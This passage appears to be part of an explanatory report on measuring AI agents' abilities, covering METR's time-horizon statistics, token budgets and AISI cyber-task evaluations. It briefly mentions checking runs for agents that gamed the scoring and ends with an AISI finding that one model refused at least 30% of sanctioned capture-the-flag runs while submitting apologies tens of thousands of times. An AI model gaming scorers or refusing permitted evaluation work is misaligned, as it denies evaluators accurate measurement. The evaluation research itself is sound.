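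The agents attempt each task several times, about eight in the original study and six in METR's current procedure. A program scores the runs, and reviewers then look for agents that gamed the scoring and check that the token budget was large enough. METR then fits a logistic curve to each agent's results:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and METR estimates h and β from the data. When t equals h, the success rate is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β describes how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. With β = 0.6, each doubling of task length divides the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by about 1.5.

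Solving the equation for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

horizon at p = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For p = 80%, the term in brackets is 1/4, so with β = 0.6 the 80% horizon is about a tenth of the 50% horizon. METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, fit this slope. The 50% horizon is about 12 hours and the 80% horizon is about 1 hour 10 minutes. The formula also gives a 20% horizon of about 120 hours, but METR's longest tasks take 30 hours, so no data support that figure.

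METR calculates the uncertainty with a bootstrap, which simulates repeating the study with a different sample of tasks. It draws task families at random, with some appearing more than once and others not at all. It then draws tasks within those families and runs within those tasks in the same way, and fits the curve again. In the original study, METR repeated this 10,000 times. The confidence interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

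The errors are correlated between models, because a sample with many easy tasks raises every model's horizon. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the trend than in any single value. They found that horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025, and that growth may have been faster since 2024. After moving to the larger suite, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models, and most of the new values fell within the old intervals.

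| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

These rounded values come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

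### What one failure shows

Suppose a new agent fails a 16-hour task, and the evaluator doesn't know whether its horizon is 4 hours or 16 hours. With β = 0.6, (16/4)^0.6 is about 2.3, so an agent with a 4-hour horizon would succeed with probability 1/(1 + 2.3), or 30%, and fail 70% of the time. An agent with a 16-hour horizon would fail 50% of the time. The failure is therefore only 1.4 times as likely with a 4-hour horizon as with a 16-hour one. An evaluator who thought the two equally likely before the test should now give the 4-hour horizon a probability of 58%.

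Statisticians call this figure of 1.4 to 1 a likelihood ratio. It depends on the length of the task:

| Task length | 4-hour agent fails | 16-hour agent fails | A failure favours the 4-hour horizon by | A success favours the 16-hour horizon by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16% | 8% | 2.1 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 |
| 1 hour | 30% | 16% | 1.9 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 4 hours | 50% | 30% | 1.6 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 |
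| 16 hours | 70% | 50% | 1.4 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 |

A failure on a 15-minute task is stronger evidence of weakness, because an agent with a 16-hour horizon should rarely fail one. A failure would raise the probability of a 4-hour horizon from 50% to 68%. But an agent with either horizon would usually pass, so a pass is almost no evidence of which horizon it has.

No single result in the table is decisive. If the agent has one of these two horizons, the evaluator would need on average nearly 40 different 16-hour tasks to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the correct horizon, or more than twice as many 15-minute tasks.

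These ratios assume that METR's curve has the right shape. Under Ord's assumption of a constant risk of failure, the 4-hour agent would fail the 16-hour task 94% of the time. The ratio would be 1.9 to 1 for that task and 3.9 to 1 for the 15-minute task. Each failure is more informative if success falls more steeply with task length, but a single failure is still weak evidence.

### Why new tasks tell more than repeated ones

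Running the same 16-hour task ten times helps an evaluator estimate the agent's success rate on that task, but it provides much less evidence about the agent's horizon. Tasks of the same length differ widely in how hard they are for AI, so a run of failures may only mean that the evaluator picked a hard one.

METR's results for GPT-5 show how large these differences are. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to its horizon at the time, GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third of the tasks, failed every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. When one model attempted the same task several times, the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent given the task's length.

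Suppose the hypothetical 16-hour agent always solves a third of the 16-hour tasks, never solves another third, and solves the rest half the time. Suppose the 4-hour agent always solves 14% of them, never solves 53%, and solves the rest half the time. Their average failure rates are still 50% and 70%, so one failure still favors the 4-hour agent by 1.4 to 1. A second failure on the same task raises the ratio to about 1.5 to 1, and further failures on that task can never raise it above 1.6 to 1. Ten failures on ten different tasks would raise it to about 28 to 1.

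Nguyen and Fithian's statistical model accounts for this by giving less weight to repeated runs of the same task. METR's bootstrap does so by sampling task families and tasks before sampling runs.

### Few long tasks and wide intervals

METR can measure a model's time horizon well only if its suite has enough tasks both shorter and longer than that horizon, and it has run short of longer tasks for the strongest models. Thomas Kwa, writing for METR in January 2026, estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. He said he did not know whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. For Opus 4.6, the interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could be real or a statistical artefact.

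A few tasks can change a model's estimated time horizon substantially. When METR excluded the roughly 15% of the suite that is public, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference came from a few research engineering tasks that Opus 4.6 nearly always solved and Opus 4.5 usually failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR attributes the change to the small number of tasks.

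The task lengths are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The tasks that look longest therefore probably include some whose lengths METR overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. Alexander Barry, who analysed this for METR, estimated that correcting for it would reduce the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40% under METR's usual curve, but stressed that the true effect could be zero or much larger.

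### The correction of March 2026

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The software had penalized steep slopes, a common way to keep estimates stable, but the penalty was strong enough to flatten every curve. This had inflated the 50% horizons of strong models, and the correction lowered recent values by up to 20%. It also raised 80% horizons, which had generally been too low.

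Even after the correction, METR's curve allows almost no failures on very easy tasks, but real agents do sometimes fail them. Those failures make the whole fitted curve shallower, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. Barry tested this by changing the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded in every run on tasks under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours.

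Barry also fitted other reasonable curves. For Opus 4.6, the choice of curve changed the 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of 2. The version that best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit gave all models the same slope. Most alternatives lowered the 50% horizons of recent models, but the new estimates generally stayed within the published intervals.

Nguyen and Fithian questioned a different assumption, that difficulty for AI rises by the same amount each time human time doubles. They estimated the relationship from the data instead and found that difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curves predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's, mainly for GPT-4-era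 models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the two sets of curves were nearly equally accurate.

The finding also weakens the 15-minute example above, since METR's curve may be inaccurate for tasks of that length. No one knows whether difficulty keeps rising steadily beyond the longest tasks in the suite, and Nguyen and Fithian warn that it could level off again or rise more steeply.

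### Horizons at 80% and 99%

METR calculates the 80% horizon from the same two numbers, h and β, so it isn't a separate measurement of reliability. According to Kwa, a model that gets better at very long tasks can end up with a shorter 80% horizon, because its new successes flatten the curve. Claude Opus 4.5 may be an example. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported a record 50% horizon for the model but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. Opus 4.5 may have been no more reliable than those models on moderate tasks, but the shape of the curve could also explain part of the result. Kwa would prefer a more flexible curve, but says METR has too few tasks to fit one.

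At 99%, the assumed curve determines almost everything. Two curves that both give a 50% horizon of 12 hours differ widely at high success rates:

| Success rate | METR's curve with β = 0.6 | Constant risk of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 1 hour 11 minutes | 3 hours 52 minutes |
| 95% | 5 minutes | 53 minutes |
| 99% | 20 seconds | 10 minutes |

Kwa estimates that METR would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths to measure a 99% horizon directly. This matches the 1% upper limit for 300 runs in the previous section. The current suite has 228 tasks across all lengths. Faulty tasks would also have to be much rarer than 1 in 100. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

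### Critics of the method

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, objected to the 50% success threshold. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he argued that reliable performance can't be inferred from 50% success, and that nobody has data at 95% or 99%. METR agrees that the data are missing, but expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend because the 50% and 80% trends have been much alike. How much this matters depends on the use, since an employer may need 99% reliability but an attacker who can easily retry does not.

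Witkin's *Against the METR graph* criticised the tasks as contrived and the human sample as small and biased. METR's tasks lack many features of real work, such as other people, scarce resources and serious penalties for mistakes. Kwa and colleagues had rated their longer tasks on 16 such "messiness" factors and found that agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but that performance on these tasks was improving at a similar rate. Kwa concedes that elite engineers would have been faster than METR's testers. He argues that errors in the human times hardly affect the doubling time, because task lengths in the suite span a factor of about 10,000. He is less sure about the trend in 2025, since most of the longer tasks have no human times.

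In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compared the benchmark with records from inside AI companies. He estimated the 80% horizon on real research tasks at about 9 minutes at Google and, after adjusting for unclear tasks and faulty tools, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's data were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

Part of that gap may depend on whose working time is used to measure task length. When METR tested agents on its own software problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the agents performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict. If the same factor applied at OpenAI, 16 minutes of an insider's work would take an outsider between 80 minutes and almost 5 hours, which is still less than the roughly 9 hours that Naam's comparison implies. METR has also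 found much shorter horizons outside software, including horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require an agent to operate a computer by sight.

Naam also argues that the real horizon is growing much more slowly than the benchmark suggests. According to OpenAI figures in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, agents' success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October on tasks of 2 to 4 hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of 4 to 8 hours. As a rough check, a curve of METR's type through these points gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October. The 80% horizon rises only from 13 to 16 minutes. Two points per month are too few to establish a curve, and the 80% values lie far below the task lengths OpenAI reported. But both sides could be right about these tasks if agents are succeeding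 more often at long ones while their reliability on short ones improves slowly.

### METR's update of November 2026

METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The measurements added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report. The exponential trend continued on tasks that a program can check.

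*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, and the working-week result depends heavily on the new tasks and on how accurately METR estimated their lengths, because a working week is longer than any task in the earlier suite.

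The models did worse on tasks where success depends on judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks are relevant to whether AI could automate AI research. A long time horizon on checkable software tasks would not have predicted either failure.

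## Success rates and the computing budget of the test

An agent that needs 3 million tokens to capture a flag will fail every run if the evaluator stops it at 2 million. More runs won't correct this, because they only give a better estimate of the success rate at the same budget. Evaluators have to vary the budget to find out how much it affects the success rate.

### How runs end

A run can end because the agent succeeds, gives up, or reaches a limit on tokens, turns (single actions by the agent), time or money. When a run reaches its limit, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent would have succeeded with a larger budget. Statisticians call this a censored observation. The same problem arises in a medical trial that ends while some patients are still alive. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) writes the observation as min{T, C}, where T is the number of interactions the agent needs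 to succeed and C is the number at which observation stops.

Suppose the evaluator gives the invented agent from the first section 10 million tokens instead of 2 million and runs it ten times. It captures the flag in five runs, after 0.4, 0.9, 1.8, 4 and 7 million tokens. It gives up in two others, after 0.6 and 3 million, and the last three reach the cap. With an unlimited budget, the success rate in these ten runs would be between 50% and 80%, depending on how many of the three capped runs succeeded.

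A larger budget can't help the two runs in which the agent gave up unless the scaffold makes the agent continue. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) set a target of 100 million tokens per task and resumed the same session whenever an agent stopped early.

### From runs to a curve

A cumulative success curve shows what share of runs had succeeded by each token count. McFadyen and colleagues start with a curve for each run:

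S(t) = s if κ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise

Here s is the run's final score and κ is the number of tokens the agent had used when it first reached that score. The cumulative success curve is the average of these curves over all runs. For the invented agent, it reaches 10% at 0.5 million tokens, 20% at 1 million, 30% at 2 million, 40% at 5 million and 50% at 10 million.

With this method, one set of long runs can replace separate tests at each budget. But it assumes that an agent with a cap of 2 million tokens would act as it did in the first 2 million tokens of a longer run. METR (2026), in a July note on measures of ability, points out that this holds only if the agent's actions don't depend on what it expects to happen later. A person with a week to solve a problem will approach it differently from someone with a day, and the same may be true of an agent that knows its budget. METR thinks it is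 best to tell agents their budget, but says it is unclear how much this changes the results.

### The slope at the cap

To check whether a curve has levelled off, McFadyen and colleagues calculate its rate of improvement at the cap:

g = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log₁₀(2)

The numerator is the gain in success rate, y, from the last doubling of the budget. Dividing it by log₁₀(2), about 0.30, converts it into percentage points per tenfold increase in the budget. The invented agent's success rate rises from 40% to 50% over the last doubling, so g is about 33 points.

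If the curve is still rising at the cap, the final score is only a lower bound, but the slope doesn't show how much further the curve would rise. The slope can also depend on very few runs. The invented agent's slope would be zero without the run that succeeded at 7 million tokens.

McFadyen and colleagues describe growth in the success rate as weak if it is below 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in the computing budget. Most of their benchmarks have about 100 tasks, with five runs per task under each set of rules. If two of 500 runs succeed in the second half of the budget, growth exceeds 1 point. Their FrontierMath set has only 12 tasks, so one such success among 60 runs raises growth by 5.5 points.

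### The AISI and Irregular study

Larger budgets made less difference to earlier models. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that all the models they studied did better with more tokens, but that most levelled off far below their limits. These models often lost track of their progress, recovered poorly from failures and struggled to plan over long tasks.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published with Irregular in March 2026, reported that newer models made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allowed for cyber tasks. Each organisation ran some of its private tasks on models released up to and including November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. AISI used a compaction tool to fit more of each run's history into the limited amount of text a model can process at once, and Irregular used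 a similar method.

Both older and newer models gained from the larger budgets, but the newer ones kept improving up to higher budgets. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that the models could not do these tasks.

AISI found that success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. For example, AISI suggests that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, an average of about 5 points per doubling. If that rate continued, reaching 50% would take roughly 650 million tokens.

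Individual runs were cheap. At the 50-million-token limit, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. Irregular's averages ranged from under $1 for easier challenges to $20 for most hard ones, with a few approaching $100. The total cost grows with the number of tasks and repeats. At AISI's average, five runs on each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,600 per model.

AISI listed three limits to these findings. The study covered only cyber tasks. It could not measure how much of the gain came from the models rather than the scaffolds, although comparisons with the same type of scaffold suggested that the model mattered. It included enough runs to show that larger budgets helped, but too few to estimate the success rates precisely.

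In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues looked at individual tasks to explain the straight line. They found that the number of tokens an agent needs for a particular task varies within a narrow range on a logarithmic scale. The success rate on one task therefore rises steeply around a typical token count. The average over many tasks rises smoothly because their typical counts differ, so the agent can complete more of them with each increase in budget.

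This makes failures at a small budget a poor guide to results at a larger one. If an agent usually needs about 5 million tokens for a task, it may fail all thirty runs capped at 1 million. Those failures set an upper limit of 9.5% on its success rate at 1 million tokens, but its rate at 10 million could be close to 100%.

### Seven benchmarks and two kinds of feedback

McFadyen and colleagues tested whether larger budgets also help outside cyber security. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. TerminalBench contains command-line tasks, and SWE-Bench Pro contains realistic software engineering problems. FrontierMath contains expert-level mathematics, Humanity's Last Exam contains expert questions from many fields, and HealthBench scores medical answers against criteria written by doctors. They also reused AISI's results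 on 71 capture-the-flag tasks and one network simulation, which brought the total to 12 models.

Every agent used the same simple scaffold and could submit up to 999 answers in a run. In half the runs on the five main benchmarks, the agent learned after each submission whether its answer was correct, and the run ended at the first fully correct answer. In the other half, the agent received only a message that its answer had been saved. Each model ran five times on each task under each condition.

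| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Average gain (points) | Gain with feedback | Gain without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.9 | 11.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 15.5 | 8.3 |
| TerminalBench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
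| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam also varied widely between models. On FrontierMath, the average gain was between one and two extra problems out of 12, and the newer models may have seen some of these public problems in training.

The budgets also grew by very different amounts. HealthBench's grew more than 600-fold with almost no effect, while TerminalBench's grew by only 37%. If each gain were spread evenly over the logarithm of the budget, a tenfold increase would add about 12 points on FrontierMath, 9 on TerminalBench, 6 on Humanity's Last Exam, 1 on SWE-Bench Pro and 0.1 on HealthBench. By this rough measure, TerminalBench is among the benchmarks where extra tokens help most. All six models were still improving on it at the cap, as were all ten models on the capture-the-flag tasks.

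### Two figures for TerminalBench

In a follow-up to the March study, AISI reported that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on software engineering tasks, including TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro. This comparison and those in the table start from different budgets, so the result does not necessarily conflict with the table's gains of 1.3 and 0.3 points.

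TerminalBench's public leaderboard limits time instead of tokens. The limits range from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours depending on the task, with a median of 15 minutes. McFadyen and colleagues estimated that agents would use between about 0.9 million and 7.3 million tokens within these limits, and they measured the gain starting from the upper estimate. Their figure therefore excludes any improvement between 1 million and 7.3 million tokens, which AISI's figure includes. McFadyen and colleagues also started from the upper estimate for SWE-Bench Pro, where the estimates range from about 0.5 million to 16 million tokens.

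Since the median TerminalBench task has a 15-minute limit, 7.3 million tokens is generous for most tasks. The gain above 1 million tokens is a better measure of how much the public leaderboard understates these models' performance. The smaller figure is relevant to an evaluator who already allows 7 million tokens.

### Reach, reliability and efficiency

A newer model can score higher because it solves tasks that older models couldn't, solves the same tasks more often, or needs fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues measured these changes separately as reach, reliability and efficiency. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two separate runs, so a single lucky success doesn't count. Reliability is the share of successful runs on those tasks, and efficiency is the number of output tokens a successful run needs.

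On the capture-the-flag tasks, newer models improved on all three measures. Using a fitted model, the researchers estimated that a task of average difficulty was 49 points more likely to be within reach of the newest AI model than of the oldest, released a year earlier. On tasks within reach, reliability rose by 22 points and token use fell by three quarters. Some of the drop in tokens could be because each model solved a different set of tasks, but on the 27 tasks that every model could solve, the newest still needed about 60% fewer tokens than the oldest.

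Reach improved on all six benchmarks in this analysis and reliability on all except HealthBench, but efficiency did not clearly improve on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. If newer models only became more efficient, a test with a small fixed budget would still show their progress, because they would solve the same tasks with fewer tokens. But such a test can fail to show growth in reach if the newly solvable tasks need many tokens.

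AISI concludes that newer models gain more from extra computation than older ones. The evidence is strongest in cyber security. On the capture-the-flag tasks, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, each tenfold increase in tokens raised success rates clearly more for newer models, but the other three benchmarks showed little or no such trend. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, also found that the largest useful token budget has grown over time, but saw no consistent trend in the gain per token. AISI notes that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks.

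### Longer tasks need larger budgets

AISI compared how long a skilled person takes with the fewest tokens any agent had needed on each of 211 METR software tasks and 78 capture-the-flag tasks. The number of tokens rose roughly as human time to the power of 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens.

AISI gives figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long one. These figures are rough, since they grow faster than the fitted relationship. Results also varied a lot around the trend, which AISI has tested only for software and cyber tasks.

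Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* warns against confusing two reasons for rising token use. An agent may use more tokens on the same task, or it may take on larger tasks that need more work. AISI's finding is an example of the second. An agent that uses 50 million tokens on a 10-hour task isn't necessarily inefficient.

Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed token cap cuts them off first. This can lower a model's measured time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds at a given rate. For the strongest models, AISI estimated an 80% time horizon on cyber tasks of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. One recent model's horizon rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours.

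The larger budget also made progress look faster. Among models released over the past year, AISI's trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because the extra tokens lengthened newer models' horizons more. AISI had previously estimated that horizons doubled every 4.7 months with the smaller budget. If that rate also held over the past year, the steeper trend would mean a doubling about every 3 months.

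The 14-hour estimate is uncertain because it exceeds the length of the longest task in the suite, which was 12 hours when AISI described the suite in May 2026. AISI said then that it could not calculate horizons without the 2.5-million-token cap because success rates were too high. It used a penalised fit for the later estimates, which keeps a curve stable when there are few failures to determine its shape. The estimate for the strongest models, and the trend that depends on it, are therefore sensitive to the assumed curve.

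### A contrary result from METR

METR (2026) found in February that quadrupling the token budget barely changed Claude Opus 4.5's preliminary time horizon on METR's own tasks. The model ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, first with 8 million tokens per run. Its results had not clearly levelled off by that cap, so METR repeated the measurement with 32 million.

This doesn't directly contradict AISI, since METR tested a single model on software tasks and started from a budget more than three times AISI's lower one. But it shows that a curve can still be rising at the cap even if more tokens would add little. METR's agents could see how many tokens they had left, and METR suggests that an agent with too few tokens might rush to submit many solutions just before the limit, which would make the curve jump at the end. With a larger budget, the same submissions might come later. Evaluators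 can check for this by repeating some runs with a larger cap, as METR did.

### One long run or ten short ones

An evaluator with a budget of 10 million tokens for a task can use it on one long run, which gives the agent time to explore and correct its mistakes, or on ten fresh runs of 1 million tokens each. Researchers call these serial and parallel spending. McFadyen and colleagues compared them at the same total budget and counted a task as solved if any run succeeded, which is the pass@k measure from the earlier section.

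| Benchmark | Solved with one long run | Solved with ten shorter runs | Total budget at which ten runs become better |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50% | 78% | about 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 42% | 61% | about 219,000 tokens |
| TerminalBench | 66% | 72% | 5–10 million tokens |
| FrontierMath | 63% | 65% | 9–10 million tokens |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67% | 70% | 23–30 million tokens |

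Fresh starts help most on question-and-answer benchmarks, where an attempt can be short. On tasks where an agent works on a computer system, splitting the budget into runs that are too short leaves all of them unfinished. This fits the finding of Jorgensen and colleagues that runs of the same task need similar numbers of tokens. If a task usually takes 5 million tokens, ten runs of 1 million would probably all fail.

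Newer models generally gained less from fresh starts. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly worse with ten short runs than with one long run. An evaluator who replaces long runs with many short ones to save money may therefore underestimate the newest models most.

HealthBench's large gain may partly come from scoring errors. Another language model graded the answers, and about 17% of the grades checked were too high by more than 0.2 on a scale where full marks are 1. About as many were too low by more than 0.2. McFadyen and colleagues argue that these errors cancel out on average. But a task counts as solved if the best of ten answers scores high enough, so a grade that is too high can turn a failure into a success, while grades that are too low matter less. Runs with repeated submissions have the same problem because they also keep the highest score.

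### Feedback on correctness

Feedback on whether an answer is correct lets an agent keep trying only when it is wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions raised the success rate by 25 points with feedback and 9 points without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16 points with feedback and 13 without. Feedback had no clear effect on the overall chance of success on the other three benchmarks.

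A real user would have this feedback on some tasks but not others. An attacker can test a captured password immediately, but someone who asks an expert question from Humanity's Last Exam usually has no answer key. For that person, the 15.5-point gain from a larger budget overstates what the model could provide.

Even the results without feedback may be too optimistic, because a run counted as successful if any of its submissions was correct, even if the agent later replaced it with a wrong one. When the researchers scored only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. On SWE-Bench Pro, scoring only the last submission made no difference, because the models kept their correct answers.

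*Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) describes a similar problem in work on proofs. A run in which the agent never produces a correct proof scores zero, and so does a run in which it has a correct proof in memory but submits a flawed revision. A user who could check proofs would benefit from the second run. McFadyen and colleagues found in a small pilot that another language model could sometimes choose the best answer and recover much of the lost performance.

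### When the protocol causes the plateau

The rules of a test can flatten a curve even if the model has not reached its limit. In McFadyen and colleagues' study, a run stopped if a language model judged that the agent had submitted essentially the same answer three or more times in a row. This rule saved money on agents that were stuck. It also ended many runs long before they reached the token cap:

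| Benchmark, without feedback | Runs stopped for repeated answers | Runs that used the whole budget |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 100% | 0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 98% | 2% |
| FrontierMath | 94% | 6% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 92% | 8% |
| TerminalBench | 66% | 34% |

HealthBench allowed agents 10 million tokens, but they used only part of that budget productively. Its curve went flat because they stopped producing better answers and began to repeat themselves. The curve doesn't show what they might have achieved with a scaffold that pushed them to try new approaches for the full 10 million tokens.

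*Thinking Before Thinking* proposes reporting the share of the budget that an agent uses. A low share can be sensible if the agent has finished, so readers need the score to interpret it. For the same reason, *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) reports the tokens and money spent. It also treats each success rate as an estimate for one stated combination of model, task, tools and budget, rather than a fixed property of the model.

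Some tasks probably gain little from more computation. An agent that doesn't know a medical fact and can't look it up won't discover it by thinking longer. AISI expects extra tokens to help most when agents can check their own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. This would explain the large gains on cyber tasks, but not the small ones on SWE-Bench Pro, where agents can also run code. The usual budget for that benchmark, up to 16 million tokens, may already have been enough for most of the problems the models could solve.

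### Choosing a budget

AISI and Irregular suggest calculating the cost per success at several budgets and choosing the one where it is lowest. With a very small budget, few runs succeed and each success is expensive. With a very large one, the evaluator pays for runs in which the agent has already made a fatal mistake. The ten runs of the invented agent show how this works:

| Cap per run (tokens) | Successes in ten runs | Total tokens used | Tokens per success |
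|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million | 1 | 4.9 million | 4.9 million |
| 1 million | 2 | 8.9 million | 4.5 million |
| 2 million | 3 | 15.7 million | 5.2 million |
| 5 million | 4 | 30.7 million | 7.7 million |
| 10 million | 5 | 47.7 million | 9.5 million |

Each success costs least on average with a cap of 1 million tokens, even though the success rate is only 20% at that cap and rises to 50% at 10 million. The 1-million-token cap is therefore the best of these for an attacker who can retry freely, and it lets the evaluator estimate the lowest cost of a successful attack. An attacker with only one chance would pay for the larger budget, so the 1-million-token cap is a poor choice for estimating the most an agent could do.

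The rule can be even more misleading for a whole set of tasks. Easy tasks produce many successes with little compute, which can keep the overall minimum at a low budget while the hardest tasks remain unsolved. AISI and Irregular calculated their curves on difficult challenges, which reduces this problem.

AISI is also developing "minimum informative budgets", which an evaluator finds by raising the cap until further increases no longer add tasks that the model can solve repeatedly. This suits a claim about the limits of a model's ability better than the lowest cost per success does, but it can be expensive, and the number of such tasks may never stop growing. METR's July note cites AlphaCode, an older programming system that solved almost no problems on the first attempt, over 15% with 1,000 attempts and over 30% with a million.

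Evaluators who can't find a plateau have to decide how much a realistic attacker would spend. McFadyen and colleagues note that results at small budgets show what people with few resources could do, while large budgets are more relevant to well-funded groups. Evaluators can also compare the budget with the cost of human labour. At an assumed wage of $100 an hour, paying a person to do a 12-hour task would cost $1,200. METR's 2024 protocol recommends a budget of at least twice the cost of the labour, which would be at least $2,400 per run. AISI's most expensive run in the March study cost less than $60, so even 50 million tokens can be a modest budget for the longest tasks. As prices fall, more people will also be able to afford larger budgets.

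Smaller tests may eventually replace some of the long runs. Jorgensen and colleagues found that a statistical model fitted to 20 runs, each stopped at 1 million tokens, could distinguish successive generations of models. The full evaluation required five runs on each of 107 tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per run, or as many as 27 billion in total. But the short runs could not reliably predict which new tasks a new model would solve. They may be good enough to rank models, but an evaluator who wants to show that a model cannot do a dangerous task still needs the long runs.

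Many published results don't include enough information to judge the budget. McFadyen and colleagues examined 61 sources that reported scores on these benchmarks, including system cards, leaderboards and research papers. They found that 69% gave no token limit, 77% gave no time limit and 56% did not state how many runs the agent made on each task.

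## How tools, prompts and further training change the result

An agent with plenty of tokens can still fail for reasons that have little to do with ability. The invented agent in the first section had 1.4 million tokens left when it gave up on the database. It may have had too little training in working alone, an unclear prompt, the wrong tools or a scaffold that dropped important information. Models also refuse some tasks, and software bugs can spoil runs that would otherwise succeed.

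### How evaluators find the obstacles

AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covers 6,390 transcripts, the complete logs of runs in which nine unnamed models from two developers each attempted 71 capture-the-flag tasks ten times. Researchers read a sample of the failed runs, then used software to count the patterns they had noticed.

Refusals caused the most serious fault. One model refused to engage in at least 30% of its runs, but these runs looked busy because it kept entering its apology into the tool for submitting flags. It called this tool about 60,000 times in 710 attempts. Many of the model's transcripts were about 800 messages long, and AISI found that 95% of the model's messages in them were refusals. If a model refuses 30% of its runs and succeeds in half of the rest, its measured success rate is 35% instead of 50%.

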